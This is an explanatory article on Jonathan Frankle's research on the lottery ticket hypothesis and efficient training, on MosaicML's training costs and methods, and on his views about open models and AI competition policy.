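# Jonathan Frankle on efficient training, open models and AI policy

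## Frankle's career and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Jonathan Frankle is a computer scientist who studies how neural networks learn and how much computation they need to do so. He is chief AI scientist at Databricks, a data and AI software company, where he leads the research team. He joined when Databricks bought MosaicML, a start-up where he was part of the founding team. His best-known work is the "lottery ticket hypothesis", a claim about small trainable networks inside large ones, which he developed at MIT with his doctoral adviser, Michael Carbin. He also works on technology policy.

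Frankle studied computer science at Princeton, where he researched programming languages, and then worked on technology policy at Georgetown Law for a year. At MIT he wrote a paper on cryptography before moving to machine learning, in which he had taken no classes before graduate school. In *Jonathan Frankle*, a Gradient Dissent podcast interview from the week of his dissertation defence, he said that all these subjects attracted him because they are messy, hard to measure and lack a neat proof. By the time he received his doctorate in 2023, the lottery ticket paper had won a best paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. His dissertation later won the 2023 AAAI/ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award.

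### Weights, training and pruning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. The weights start at random values. Each training step, called an iteration, runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, and one pass through all the data is called an epoch. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the examples come in random order.

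Pruning means deleting weights from a network while trying to keep its accuracy. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020), a survey that Frankle co-wrote, defines it as turning a network f(x; W) into f(x; M ⊙ W′). M is a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the weights entry by entry, so a zero switches a weight off. W′ may differ from W because the remaining weights usually get further training. The most common method is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero.

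Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s, mainly to reduce the storage and computation that finished networks need. They can often remove more than 90% of the weights without harm. Researchers who trained the pruned architecture from scratch, which seems less wasteful than training a large network first, found that it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. One of Frankle's professors at MIT suggested that learning calculus is harder than knowing its rules, and that a network might likewise need more weights to learn than to store what it has learned.

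### The procedure and its results

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) tried resetting the small network's weights to their initial random values. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw random initial values θ₀ for all the weights, and save a copy.
2. Train the full network.
3. Delete a set percentage of the weights, those of smallest magnitude, and record the survivors in a mask m.
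4. Set each surviving weight back to its saved value. The result is a small, untrained network, f(x; m ⊙ θ₀).

Only the last step was new. An experimenter can delete all the unwanted weights at once, but Frankle and Carbin got smaller networks by deleting some at a time and repeating steps 2 to 4. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the original weights is left after n rounds, which is about 11% after ten rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Finding the 11% network therefore takes ten training runs, and testing how well it learns takes an eleventh.

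A small network is a "winning ticket" if, when trained on its own, it at least matches the full network's test accuracy (accuracy on examples kept out of training) in no more iterations. Frankle and Carbin looked for winning tickets in image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Network | Data | Weights in full network | Smallest winning tickets | Training conditions |
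|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 266,000 | about 3.6% of weights | ordinary |
| Conv-2, Conv-4, Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3, 2.4 and 1.7 million | just over 2% | ordinary |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | about 270,000 | 11.8% | reduced learning rate with warmup |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 1.5% | warmup |

Moderate pruning even helped. LeNet cut to 21% of its weights reached its lowest validation loss, the point where training would normally stop, 38% sooner than the full network. The three Conv networks reached that point up to 2.5 or 3.5 times faster, depending on the network, and their test accuracy rose by more than three percentage points at best.

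As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random values for its weights from the same distribution. LeNet's accuracy then fell below that of the full network once 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% with the original initial values. The pattern of connections therefore cannot account for the whole effect. The tickets' weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not just started near their final values.

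Zhuang Liu and colleagues, however, had reported that pruned networks train well from new random values. Frankle and Carbin found the same for VGG-19 with up to 80% of its weights removed. The original values mattered only when they pruned the network more heavily.

### Hypothesis and conjecture

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a winning ticket, a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network when trained from the same initial weights θ₀. In symbols, if the full network reaches accuracy a after j iterations, then there is a mask m, keeping far fewer weights, for which f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) reaches accuracy a′ ≥ a after j′ ≤ j iterations. Each ticket found is an example of what the hypothesis claims exists, but the paper's experiments could not settle how far the hypothesis holds beyond small image classifiers.

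Frankle and Carbin conjectured that when gradient descent trains a full network, it finds a well-initialised subnetwork and trains that. They said they had not tested this. If they are right, large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks, and so are more likely to contain a well-initialised one.

Frankle explained the difference between the two claims on Gradient Dissent with a thought experiment in which a ticket holding a tenth of the weights is deleted and the other nine tenths are trained. Lukas Biewald, who was interviewing him, guessed that the network would end up using another tenth in its place, and Frankle agreed. In that case the ticket is sufficient for good performance but not necessary. It may not even have had a special role in the full network, because its weights were selected for being the largest at the end of training, and magnitude is a crude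 sign of importance.

Frankle still favours the conjecture but does not know how to test it. He would have to try every subnetwork to see how many were lucky. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ subnetworks, and LeNet has 266,000 weights.

Recent work on language models lends some support to Biewald's guess. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models already trained on text contain many sparse subnetworks good enough for a further round of reinforcement learning, and that choosing weights at random reliably finds one if enough weights are kept. This result can't be applied directly to the 2018 experiments, because a pretrained model starts the new round with weights that earlier training has already improved, whereas LeNet started with random ones.

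### Why larger networks needed rewinding

As the table above shows, the procedure found no tickets at the learning rates normally used for ResNet-20 and VGG-19. Frankle and Carbin had to lower the rate or add "warmup", which raises the rate gradually from zero. The procedure also failed when other groups later tried it on deeper networks and larger datasets.

In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) changed one step: they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of from the very start. They called this rewinding, and it worked at a much larger scale. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they removed 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 network, rewound the rest to epoch 6 of 90, and lost no accuracy.

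The same group looked for the reason in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which replaced the earlier paper. Their test asks whether the random order of the data still affects where training ends up. They train a network for k steps and make two copies. Each copy then trains to the end on differently shuffled and altered images, giving final weights W₁ and W₂. Next they blend the two,

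W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂,

for 30 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1, and measure the error of every blend. The height of the barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two endpoints. If the copies misclassify 8% and 9% of images, say, and the worst blend misclassifies 40%, the barrier is 31.5 points. Below 2 points, Frankle and colleagues call the network stable, and the two solutions linearly mode connected: a straight path of low error joins them.

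Only LeNet was stable from the first step of training. For every other network, the blends did no better than random guessing. But all of those networks became stable fairly early in training, and most of the pruned networks did so sooner than the full ones.

| Network | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | iteration 2,000 (3% of training) | iteration 500 (0.8%) |
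| VGG-16 | iteration 1,000 (1.5%) | iteration 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

These heavily pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. A pruned ResNet-20 fell 3.2 points short when it was reset to the very start of training, no better than a network pruned at random, but it caught up when it was rewound to about the point where it became stable. The learning-rate changes that had made the 2018 experiments work also made the pruned networks stable. Stability and accuracy correlate closely at high sparsity and less closely elsewhere, but the experiments do not show that stability causes the accuracy.

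Rewinding also weakens the original claim. For large networks, the evidence is that a small trainable network exists once the full network has been trained briefly. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these small networks winning tickets, because their starting values are no longer random, and called them "matching" instead. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how the stability test is also used in research on combining separately trained models into one.

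### How much of a network has to be trained

The weights evidently change in some important way during those first few hundred iterations. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, had argued from small networks that all that matters about a ticket's initial weights is whether each is positive or negative. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, found that this fails in deeper networks. When they kept the signs from iteration 500 but restored the original magnitudes, the benefit of rewinding disappeared. Training without labels, for instance by having the network predict how far an image has been rotated, could roughly reproduce the early changes, but it took about 32 times as long.

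The same three researchers studied a more extreme case in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020). BatchNorm is a component that rescales and shifts the signals inside a network. The researchers trained only the numbers that control this rescaling and shifting, and froze every other weight at its random starting value. The networks performed surprisingly well given such a severe restriction, in part because training switched off around a third of the random features.

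Small networks would save money on training only if they could be found without first training the large one. Several groups proposed finding them by scoring the weights before training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues compared the leading proposals in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020). The methods generally beat random deletion but fell short of pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none matched the full network's accuracy at any sparsity where random deletion did not.

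Frankle and colleagues found a possible reason by shuffling each method's choices at random within every layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, which suggests that the methods had selected useful proportions of weights for each layer but not useful individual weights. Shuffling does harm networks pruned after training. Applying the scoring methods later in training improved accuracy, but it matched the full network's only if the researchers waited until nearly halfway through, and not always even then.

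Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* that the error of a network pruned after training is predictable. They fitted a formula to the error of more than 4,000 pruned networks. As more weights are removed, error first stays flat, then rises as a power law, then levels off at a high value. Two networks from the same family have about the same error if they have the same value of l^φ w^ψ d, where l is depth, w is width, d is the fraction of weights kept, and φ and ψ are constants fitted to the family. A wide network pruned heavily can therefore perform like a narrower one pruned lightly. When the formula was fitted to each network separately, its estimates were off by an average of less than 2% of the true error.

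It was harder to tell whether the field as a whole had made progress. Blalock and colleagues collected 81 pruning papers and found results on 195 combinations of dataset and architecture, but even the most popular combination appeared in only 22 papers. A quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other. The survey did establish that pruning works, but also that switching to a better architecture generally helps more.

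Researchers are still studying what the mask itself contributes. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) examined what information a ticket's mask encodes. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) proposes that, in very small artificial networks, a ticket works because it preserves a scaffold of early features from which training can rebuild the computation, more than because it contains a lucky set of individual weights. The same may not hold in large language models.

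### Frankle's verdict

Frankle began this work partly out of envy, because other laboratories at MIT had graphics processors for training networks and his did not. He wanted to make training cheaper, but he told Gradient Dissent that the lottery ticket work was "a bit of a swing and a miss" in that respect. Finding the small network requires first training the large one many times. The small network is also hard to run efficiently, because its missing weights are scattered irregularly and ordinary chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers.

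He went further in a 2026 interview, Scallan's *Embracing empiricism*, saying that the method is impractical for real applications and that the problem is no longer worth working on. When he sees new papers about it, he generally tells people to find something more relevant. He still called the original procedure the gold standard and said that the more efficient alternatives give lower quality. Recent work mostly supports him. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still treats repeated pruning at about 20% a round as the main way to find tickets, and describes it as compute-intensive. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) offer a search that takes less compute and does better than rewinding, but its advantage is clear only when very few weights remain.

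In Frankle's view, the work's lasting contribution is its experimental method. In 2018 many computer scientists wanted a theorem, and he had only experiments. One of the paper's reviewers disliked it for that reason, and during his search for a faculty post someone asked him, "Do you plan to do anything principled?" He told Scallan that every other science gets its knowledge by experiment, and that modern AI leaves researchers little choice but to do the same. Nobody can describe the internet mathematically, so nobody can prove much about a model trained on it. He objects to demanding proof everywhere, but he does not dismiss it, since it gave computing its theory and its cryptography.

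The theory that followed his paper shows what he means. In *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) proved that a properly pruned network needs fewer training examples and converges faster than the full one. This explains something Frankle and Carbin had only observed. But the proof assumes a network with a single hidden layer, normally distributed inputs, and a correct mask supplied in advance. In practice, finding that mask takes the most computation.

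Frankle has been blunt about the failings of experimental research, complaining to Gradient Dissent that well-known papers from about 2014 to 2017 explained their methods by effects that nobody had measured. As a remedy, he suggested in Imbue's *Jonathan Frankle, MIT* (2021) choosing questions that make a worthwhile paper whether the answer is yes or no. His own hypothesis was tested in this way. It failed on larger networks, and further experiments showed where it failed and how to change it. He told Scallan that this embrace of empirical work is the lasting impact of his dissertation, "much more than any specific insight on the size of neural networks".

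## What training costs and how he has tried to lower it

Frankle told Gradient Dissent that MosaicML was a second attempt to answer the question behind his lottery ticket work, whether everything in the usual recipe for training a network is necessary. This time he set pruning aside and looked for any change that would save time and money on the hardware people already had.

### A foundry for other companies' models

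Hanlin Tang and Naveen Rao founded MosaicML in 2021, with Frankle as founding adviser and chief scientist, according to the Kempner Institute's *Generative AI Platform Developed by Kempner’s Jonathan Frankle Acquired by Databricks* (2023). In December 2022 Frankle compared the company to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs. Customers would choose the model and provide the data, and MosaicML would train the model cheaply and correctly the first time. The company gave away its methods for speeding up training and charged for the cloud software that managed large training runs.

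Frankle thought the business would work because companies had far more data than they realised. One was using a model trained on Wikipedia text while it held 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of its own. Others could not use GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, for compliance reasons. A customer who wanted a model with 100 billion parameters would first train one with a billion, to catch mistakes such as splitting text into tokens differently for training and testing.

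Replit, a software company, was the first customer to train a language model with MosaicML. Frankle recalled in Madrona's *AI+Data in the Enterprise*, a 2025 interview, that MosaicML had few chips, so it postponed its own model to let Replit go first. He barely slept that week because nobody knew whether the run would work. It did, and about a dozen more customers signed up. According to UX Magazine, Replit trained its 3-billion-parameter coding model in three days.

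In 2022 Frankle said that MosaicML would not train a language model for itself. It did so in 2023, releasing the MPT series, and he told Madrona that this transformed the business. That June Databricks (2023) announced that it would buy MosaicML for about $1.3 billion, including retention packages for staff. Beltran (2023) described the deal as a stock acquisition in *Databricks says it’s buying MosaicML in a bid to ‘democratize A.I.’*.

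### The cost of one training run

The standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Running a finished model takes about 2N FLOP per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training takes another 4N to work out how each weight should change.

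Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports that the model has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Its training cost can be estimated in four steps.

1. The computation is 6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or about 4.0 × 10²² FLOP.
2. An Nvidia A100, the chip MosaicML used, can do at most 312 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs reach perhaps half of that, or 156 trillion.
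3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 72,000 hours on one chip. With 440 chips, that is just under seven days.
4. At $2 per chip per hour, the bill is about $143,000.

The actual run took about 9.5 days on 440 chips (100,000 chip-hours) and cost about $200,000. Those figures imply that the chips averaged 36% of their top speed. Databricks puts the utilisation of MPT models at 40–60%, but the 9.5 days also include saving copies of the model, testing it periodically and restarting after four hardware failures.

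Even the higher figure covers only the final run, at the rate MosaicML charged its customers. It leaves out salaries and the two years the company spent building its software. The training text came from ten open collections, but staff still had to filter it and run experiments to decide how much of it should be computer code. The figure also doesn't allow for failures. MPT-7B trained without human intervention, but Frankle told Gradient Dissent that everything imaginable went wrong when Facebook trained a 175-billion-parameter model.

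### Making each run faster

Composer, MosaicML's free training library, combines many small improvements. Frankle said that a sevenfold speed-up on the image classifier ResNet-50 came from 17 changes to the optimiser, the loss function and the handling of images, among other things. If their effects multiplied, each change would have contributed about 12% on average. Some use cruder data, such as smaller images, early in training, when it is good enough. Another makes training 30% faster without altering the model, by changing only how the chip's memory stores the numbers. Frankle wished he had known about it as a doctoral student.

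MosaicML lists these combined results, the first three of them measured on eight A100s:

| Model | Purpose | Before | After | Advertised speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | classifying images | 3 h 33 min | 25 min | 7× |
| BERT-Base | representing text | 10 h | 1.13 h | 8.8× |
| DeepLab v3 | labelling regions of images | 3 h 30 min | 39 min | 5.4× |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | generating images | $200,000 | $50,000 | 8× |

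The advertised numbers should be read with caution. The Stable Diffusion bill fell by a factor of four, not the advertised eight, and the ResNet-50 times imply a gain of 8.5. Savings also vary by type of model. According to the documentation for MosaicML's *Composer*, the cost of training fell from $116 to $40 for ResNet-50, but only from $255 to $145 for a small version of GPT-2, a language model. Finding a training recipe is also expensive. Databricks describes hundreds of training runs to find the one for ResNet.

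A speed-up also depends on what it is measured against. In *MosaicBERT*, a paper Frankle co-wrote, Nadeem, Sardana and colleagues (2023) gave their baseline the same fast data loading and 16-bit arithmetic as their model, so any difference in speed had to come from their other changes. The baseline took 11.5 hours to reach 83.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and MosaicBERT took 4.6. That 2.5× gain is much smaller than 8.8×, but more convincing. MosaicBERT reached 79.6 in 1.13 hours, for about $20.

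Much of the saving came from avoiding wasted work. Training normally pads short texts with blank tokens so that every text in a batch has the same length, and the chip processes the blanks too. MosaicBERT instead joins the texts end to end. It also moves less data between the chip's slow and fast memory. Its vocabulary grew from 30,522 entries to 30,528 because chips multiply matrices faster when the dimensions are multiples of 64. MosaicBERT trains faster than the baseline even though it has more parameters (137 million versus 110 million), so counting parameters, as pruning research does, can be a poor guide to training cost.

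### Choosing the data and the size

Changing the order of the data can improve a model without extra computation. Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, about a third of them from a large, lightly filtered web crawl. For the last 20% of training, they dropped that crawl and used more code and more text from specialised sources such as Wikipedia, a method they called domain upsampling.

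| Test | Same mix throughout | Upsampling in last 20% | Llama-2 7B (2 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 35.7 | 42.6 | 45.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.7 | 23.0 | 14.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.2 | 23.4 | 13.6 |

Their model beat Meta's Llama-2 7B on two of the three tests with half the training data, but remained behind on MMLU. The best share of training to give the new mix varied by test. MMLU scores peaked when the mix filled the last 10% of training and the average over all tests peaked at 20%, while mathematics and programming scores were still rising at 30%.

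The method also makes experiments on training data cheaper, since researchers can start from one nearly finished model and vary only the end of its training. Blakeney and colleagues estimate that this costs about a tenth as much as full runs. When they left the mathematical data out of the last phase, the GSM8K score fell to 11.4, below the unmodified model's. The reading comprehension score also fell, from 37.0 to 26.5, so the change evidently affected more than mathematical skill.

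How large the model should be depends on how much people will use it. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" scaling laws, the usual guide, estimate a model's prediction error L from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. More parameters or more data both reduce the error, so developers can reach the same quality with a small model trained for longer. The cheapest combination to train has around 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a paper by Frankle's team, pointed out that this ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. They held L fixed and minimised the total,

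6 × N × D(training) + 2 × N × D(inference),

where D(inference) is the number of tokens that the model will read and write over its lifetime.

A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens, could use 17% less compute in total by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. Running the larger model would take 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, and running the smaller one would take 2.8 × 10²². The smaller model would need extra training to match the larger one's quality, which reduces the net saving to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. MPT-7B was already trained well past the Chinchilla ratio, on about 150 tokens per parameter.

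The saving in dollars can be larger than the saving in compute, because generating output one token at a time may use only 1% of a chip's top speed. Sardana and colleagues calculate that, over 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needs 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest.

To check that small models keep improving with longer training, they trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Error kept falling throughout, although only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. It fell more slowly than scaling laws fitted to shorter runs predict, so the formula probably overstates the benefit of very long training. A developer also has to guess future demand before training starts.

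### Adapting an existing model

Most companies can avoid these costs by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. The popular cheap method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and learns a correction to it:

W(new) = W + γAB.

A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and γ is a scaling factor. The rank r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million (less than 1%), so it needs much less memory.

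In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues, including Frankle, measured what is lost by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. They trained Llama-2 7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code with each method. The fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the HumanEval problems. The best LoRA model solved 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning had achieved after 4 billion tokens. But LoRA kept more of the model's earlier abilities, averaging 61.7% on tests of common sense and school science, against 54.5% for full fine-tuning. When trained on smaller sets of questions and answers about code, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at a rank of 256, but not at the more commonly used ranks of 16 and 64.

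They traced the gap to the rank of the weight changes, which was 10 to 100 times higher in full fine-tuning than LoRA normally allows.

A later study disputes the claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had compared the methods using the learning rate (the size of each training step) at which each learned the most. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces their result under that rule, but finds that full fine-tuning at a lower rate can learn more and forget less than LoRA. Its comparison uses GPT-2, with the same optimiser for fine-tuning as for the original training. If the finding holds for larger models, the main remaining reason to choose LoRA would be to save memory.

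Both methods normally need examples with correct answers, which companies often lack. Databricks' *TAO*, a 2025 method that Frankle helped develop, needs only the questions. The model writes several answers to each one, a second model or a set of rules scores them, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The questions people ask while using the model can be used for another round of tuning. All the extra computation happens during tuning, so the finished model costs no more to run than the original.

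On three business tasks, including answering questions about financial documents and writing database queries, Databricks found that TAO improved two Llama models more than fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples did. Across a wider set of tasks, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 2.4 percentage points, with no gain in coding. Databricks ran these tests on its own product. TAO also requires several thousand sample questions and a reliable scorer. Databricks had already built a scorer, but a company without one would have to include that expense in the method's cost.

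### Has training become cheaper?

Frankle told Gradient Dissent in 2022 that a company would not bother to think about data quality if a model cost $10 million, but that it would at $100,000. The lower figure was realistic for a small model. At MPT-7B's actual cost per FLOP, $100,000 would train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

The announcement of the sale went further and promised that training and using language models would cost "thousands of dollars, not millions". This was true of fine-tuning, which cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars for each of the three specialised versions of MPT-7B, but not of training from scratch, which had just cost $200,000 for MPT-7B.

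The cost of training a model to a given level of ability has kept falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate applied to a small model like MPT-7B, matching it would have cost about $33,000 after one year and under $6,000 after two, even without cheaper chips. By that estimate, the promise of 2023 was right but premature.

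The most capable models cost far more to train than MPT-7B. Anthropic reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in December 2026, that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. It also credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, which supports Frankle's view that better recipes matter. But 10²⁶ FLOP is about 2,500 times what MPT-7B needed, and at MPT-7B's cost per FLOP it would come to $500 million. Newer chips do the work for less, so this is not an estimate of what Anthropic paid, but no plausible discount would bring the cost down to thousands of dollars. Anthropic still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

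Frankle's forecast about who would train models has held up less well. In 2022 he expected hundreds, possibly thousands, of companies to build large models from scratch. By 2025 he was telling Madrona that they no longer needed to, because they could customise good open models. Their largest saving came from someone else paying for the first stage of training. According to UX Magazine, he was already telling companies in 2023 to try prompting first, then fine-tuning, and to train from scratch only if all else failed.

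He still argues for custom models, but now mainly because they cost less to run. In a 2026 interview with Hiner, *Why Databricks rejects AI lock-in*, he said training its own models was the best way for Databricks to get the fastest and most cost-effective ones for its products. He recommended the same to customers "once they're committed to a use case". He gave no figures, and Databricks sells the technology.

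The condition about commitment matters because a custom model is worthwhile financially only if it saves more than it cost to make. If tuning one costs $10,000 and saves $1 per million tokens, the company breaks even after 10 billion tokens. A company that uses the model heavily will reach that point quickly, but one that is still experimenting may not, especially if general models get cheaper in the meantime and reduce the saving on each token.

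## Open models: having the weights and knowing how they were made

A company that customises an open model depends on somebody else having trained it and given it away. Frankle favours giving models away but dislikes the term "open source" for it. In January 2024, on a panel at a Tech Summit held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, the moderator asked him what the term meant for AI models. He called it his "number one pet peeve" (FTC transcript, 2024).

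### Two meanings of "open source"

The term "open source" comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and share the code that programmers wrote. A model's weights come from training instead, so a person can have them all without knowing what data or settings produced them. Frankle therefore distinguishes between having a model's weights and knowing how they were made.

- **Access** means having the weights themselves, so that you can run the model and alter it.
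- **Transparency** means knowing how the developer built the model, including the training data and the settings of the training run.

Frankle used Meta's Llama 2 as his example of access without transparency. Anyone could work with its weights, but Meta said little in its paper about the data. He used OpenAI's GPT-4 as his example of a model without access, since customers could only talk to it. He reserves "full-on open source" for models that offer both access and transparency, and complained that people often use the phrase when they mean only access.

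He also told the panel why transparency had declined. When he was a student, the big industrial laboratories routinely published their advances. Google published the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and other laboratories built on it. Then competition made methods too valuable to share, and uncertainty about which training data was legal gave companies a second reason for secrecy.

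### The case for access

Frankle told the FTC panel that open models have three practical benefits, all of which come from access. Users, from hobbyists to Fortune 500 companies, can customise the model as they like. The model doesn't change unexpectedly, whereas OpenAI might update or retire a model that a customer's product relies on. Users also control their costs, because they can run the model themselves and know what they are paying for.

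His own later remarks weaken the first of these. In Tyson and Wilson's *Nuclear Fusion, No Power Lines*, a podcast interview, he said that someone who only writes prompts for Claude, Anthropic's closed model, is in a sense still training it, with words as the parameters. He added that if a string of random emoji raised accuracy by 50%, using it would be basically the same as fine-tuning. These remarks suggest that customers of closed models can also do some customising. The argument about stability is stronger, because a prompt tuned to one version of a model may stop working on the next, and only someone who has the weights can be sure of keeping the old version.

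Frankle also values open models as an academic. Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter on the same panel, repeated a comparison from social media in which Meta expected to have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024 and Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the leading American AI programmes, had 350. Researchers with a thousandth of the chips can't train the models that companies like Meta release, but they can study them. Frankle said his students were doing great science on models that had cost someone else millions of dollars. In MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models*, he recalled his own lack of chips at MIT and asked, "Why can't we all get to do this stuff and get to do science?"

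Having only a model's weights limits what researchers can find out. If the model does well on a test, they may be unable to tell whether it had seen the answers in training. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, who spoke after the panel, took up Frankle's point about secrecy and added that knowing a system's training data helps in judging whether it will work worse for some groups of people than for others.

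### Many models or a few

More broadly, Frankle believes that many organisations should build models. He complained to the FTC panel that people in policy assume every AI business is like OpenAI's, which sells access to one very powerful general model. He told MIT EECS that a company usually wants to solve one problem, and that a model customised for that problem can outperform a general one on it. He told Tyson and Wilson that talent is widely distributed, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He thought DeepSeek showed that good scientists with decent resources can build a world-class model if they have time to work carefully. Richer laboratories spend money on chips and experienced staff to go faster.

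In *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*, a 2024 post on Berkeley's AI research blog, Zaharia, Khattab, Frankle and colleagues made the more technical argument that the best results increasingly come from systems with several parts instead of from a single model. Databricks' *Compound AI Systems* describes such systems as combinations of models, tools and agents that handle steps like retrieving information and planning. For instance, a company's question-answering system might use a search program to find the relevant documents, one model to write an answer, and a second model to check it.

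The other parts of a system can add a lot to what a model achieves alone. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem 30% of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts, and a testing program can recognise a correct one, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The gain is smaller in practice because real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, and many tasks have no reliable test. But a mediocre model in a good system can outdo a better model used alone, so companies have less reason to depend on whoever has the best model.

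This supports Frankle's belief only up to a point. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a compound system and a single model can directly replace each other. For example, a self-driving car can use a separate network for each sensor and combine their predictions, or use one network that takes in data from all the sensors at once. Advances in one approach also help the other, so a stronger single model may later do work that now needs several parts. A developer can also build a compound system entirely from closed models.

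### Is the market competitive?

Frankle told the FTC that competition was "incredibly intense" at every level, from chips to finished models. Cloud companies competed for his business daily, new ones had appeared, and more chip makers were entering the market.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replied that companies building open models still work in a highly concentrated industry. The largest firms keep their advantages in data and resources, and open developers depend on them too. She concluded that open models are no substitute for structural remedies, in which regulators intervene in the market itself. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, had said on an earlier panel that three companies dominated cloud computing, one dominated the design of advanced chips, another dominated their manufacture, and a single firm supplied the lithography machines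 that chip factories need.

Both accounts can be true. Three suppliers may compete hard for a customer as large as Databricks without offering a start-up the same terms. Open weights save a newcomer the cost of training a model from scratch, but it still has to rent chips and obtain good data. Frankle named hand-labelled data as one of the most expensive inputs to a model. He also gave the example of Llama 2, which Meta put through 14 rounds of testing, human feedback and adjustment. He reckoned that this took three to six months, at one or two weeks a round, and that a start-up racing to release a product might be tempted to skip it. His evidence on these points supports Kak.

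### His doubts

Frankle himself raised problems with open models. He did not understand how companies could afford to keep giving away models that cost tens of millions of dollars, so he was unsure whether a business should rely on them in the long term. He also worried about start-ups that spend all their money on a model and then see a much larger company release a better one for free. This is awkward for his wider case, because a free model that helps thousands of users may also reduce the number of independent developers.

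The third problem was misuse, which he left to others because it was not his area of expertise. He did observe that people who are given control over an artefact really do control it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had developed the point in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They do not object to the release of most models, but argue that some future ones may be capable enough to help people cause extreme harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer can't take the weights back. They conclude that the risks of releasing such models may outweigh the benefits, and that developers should pursue many of the same benefits in other ways.

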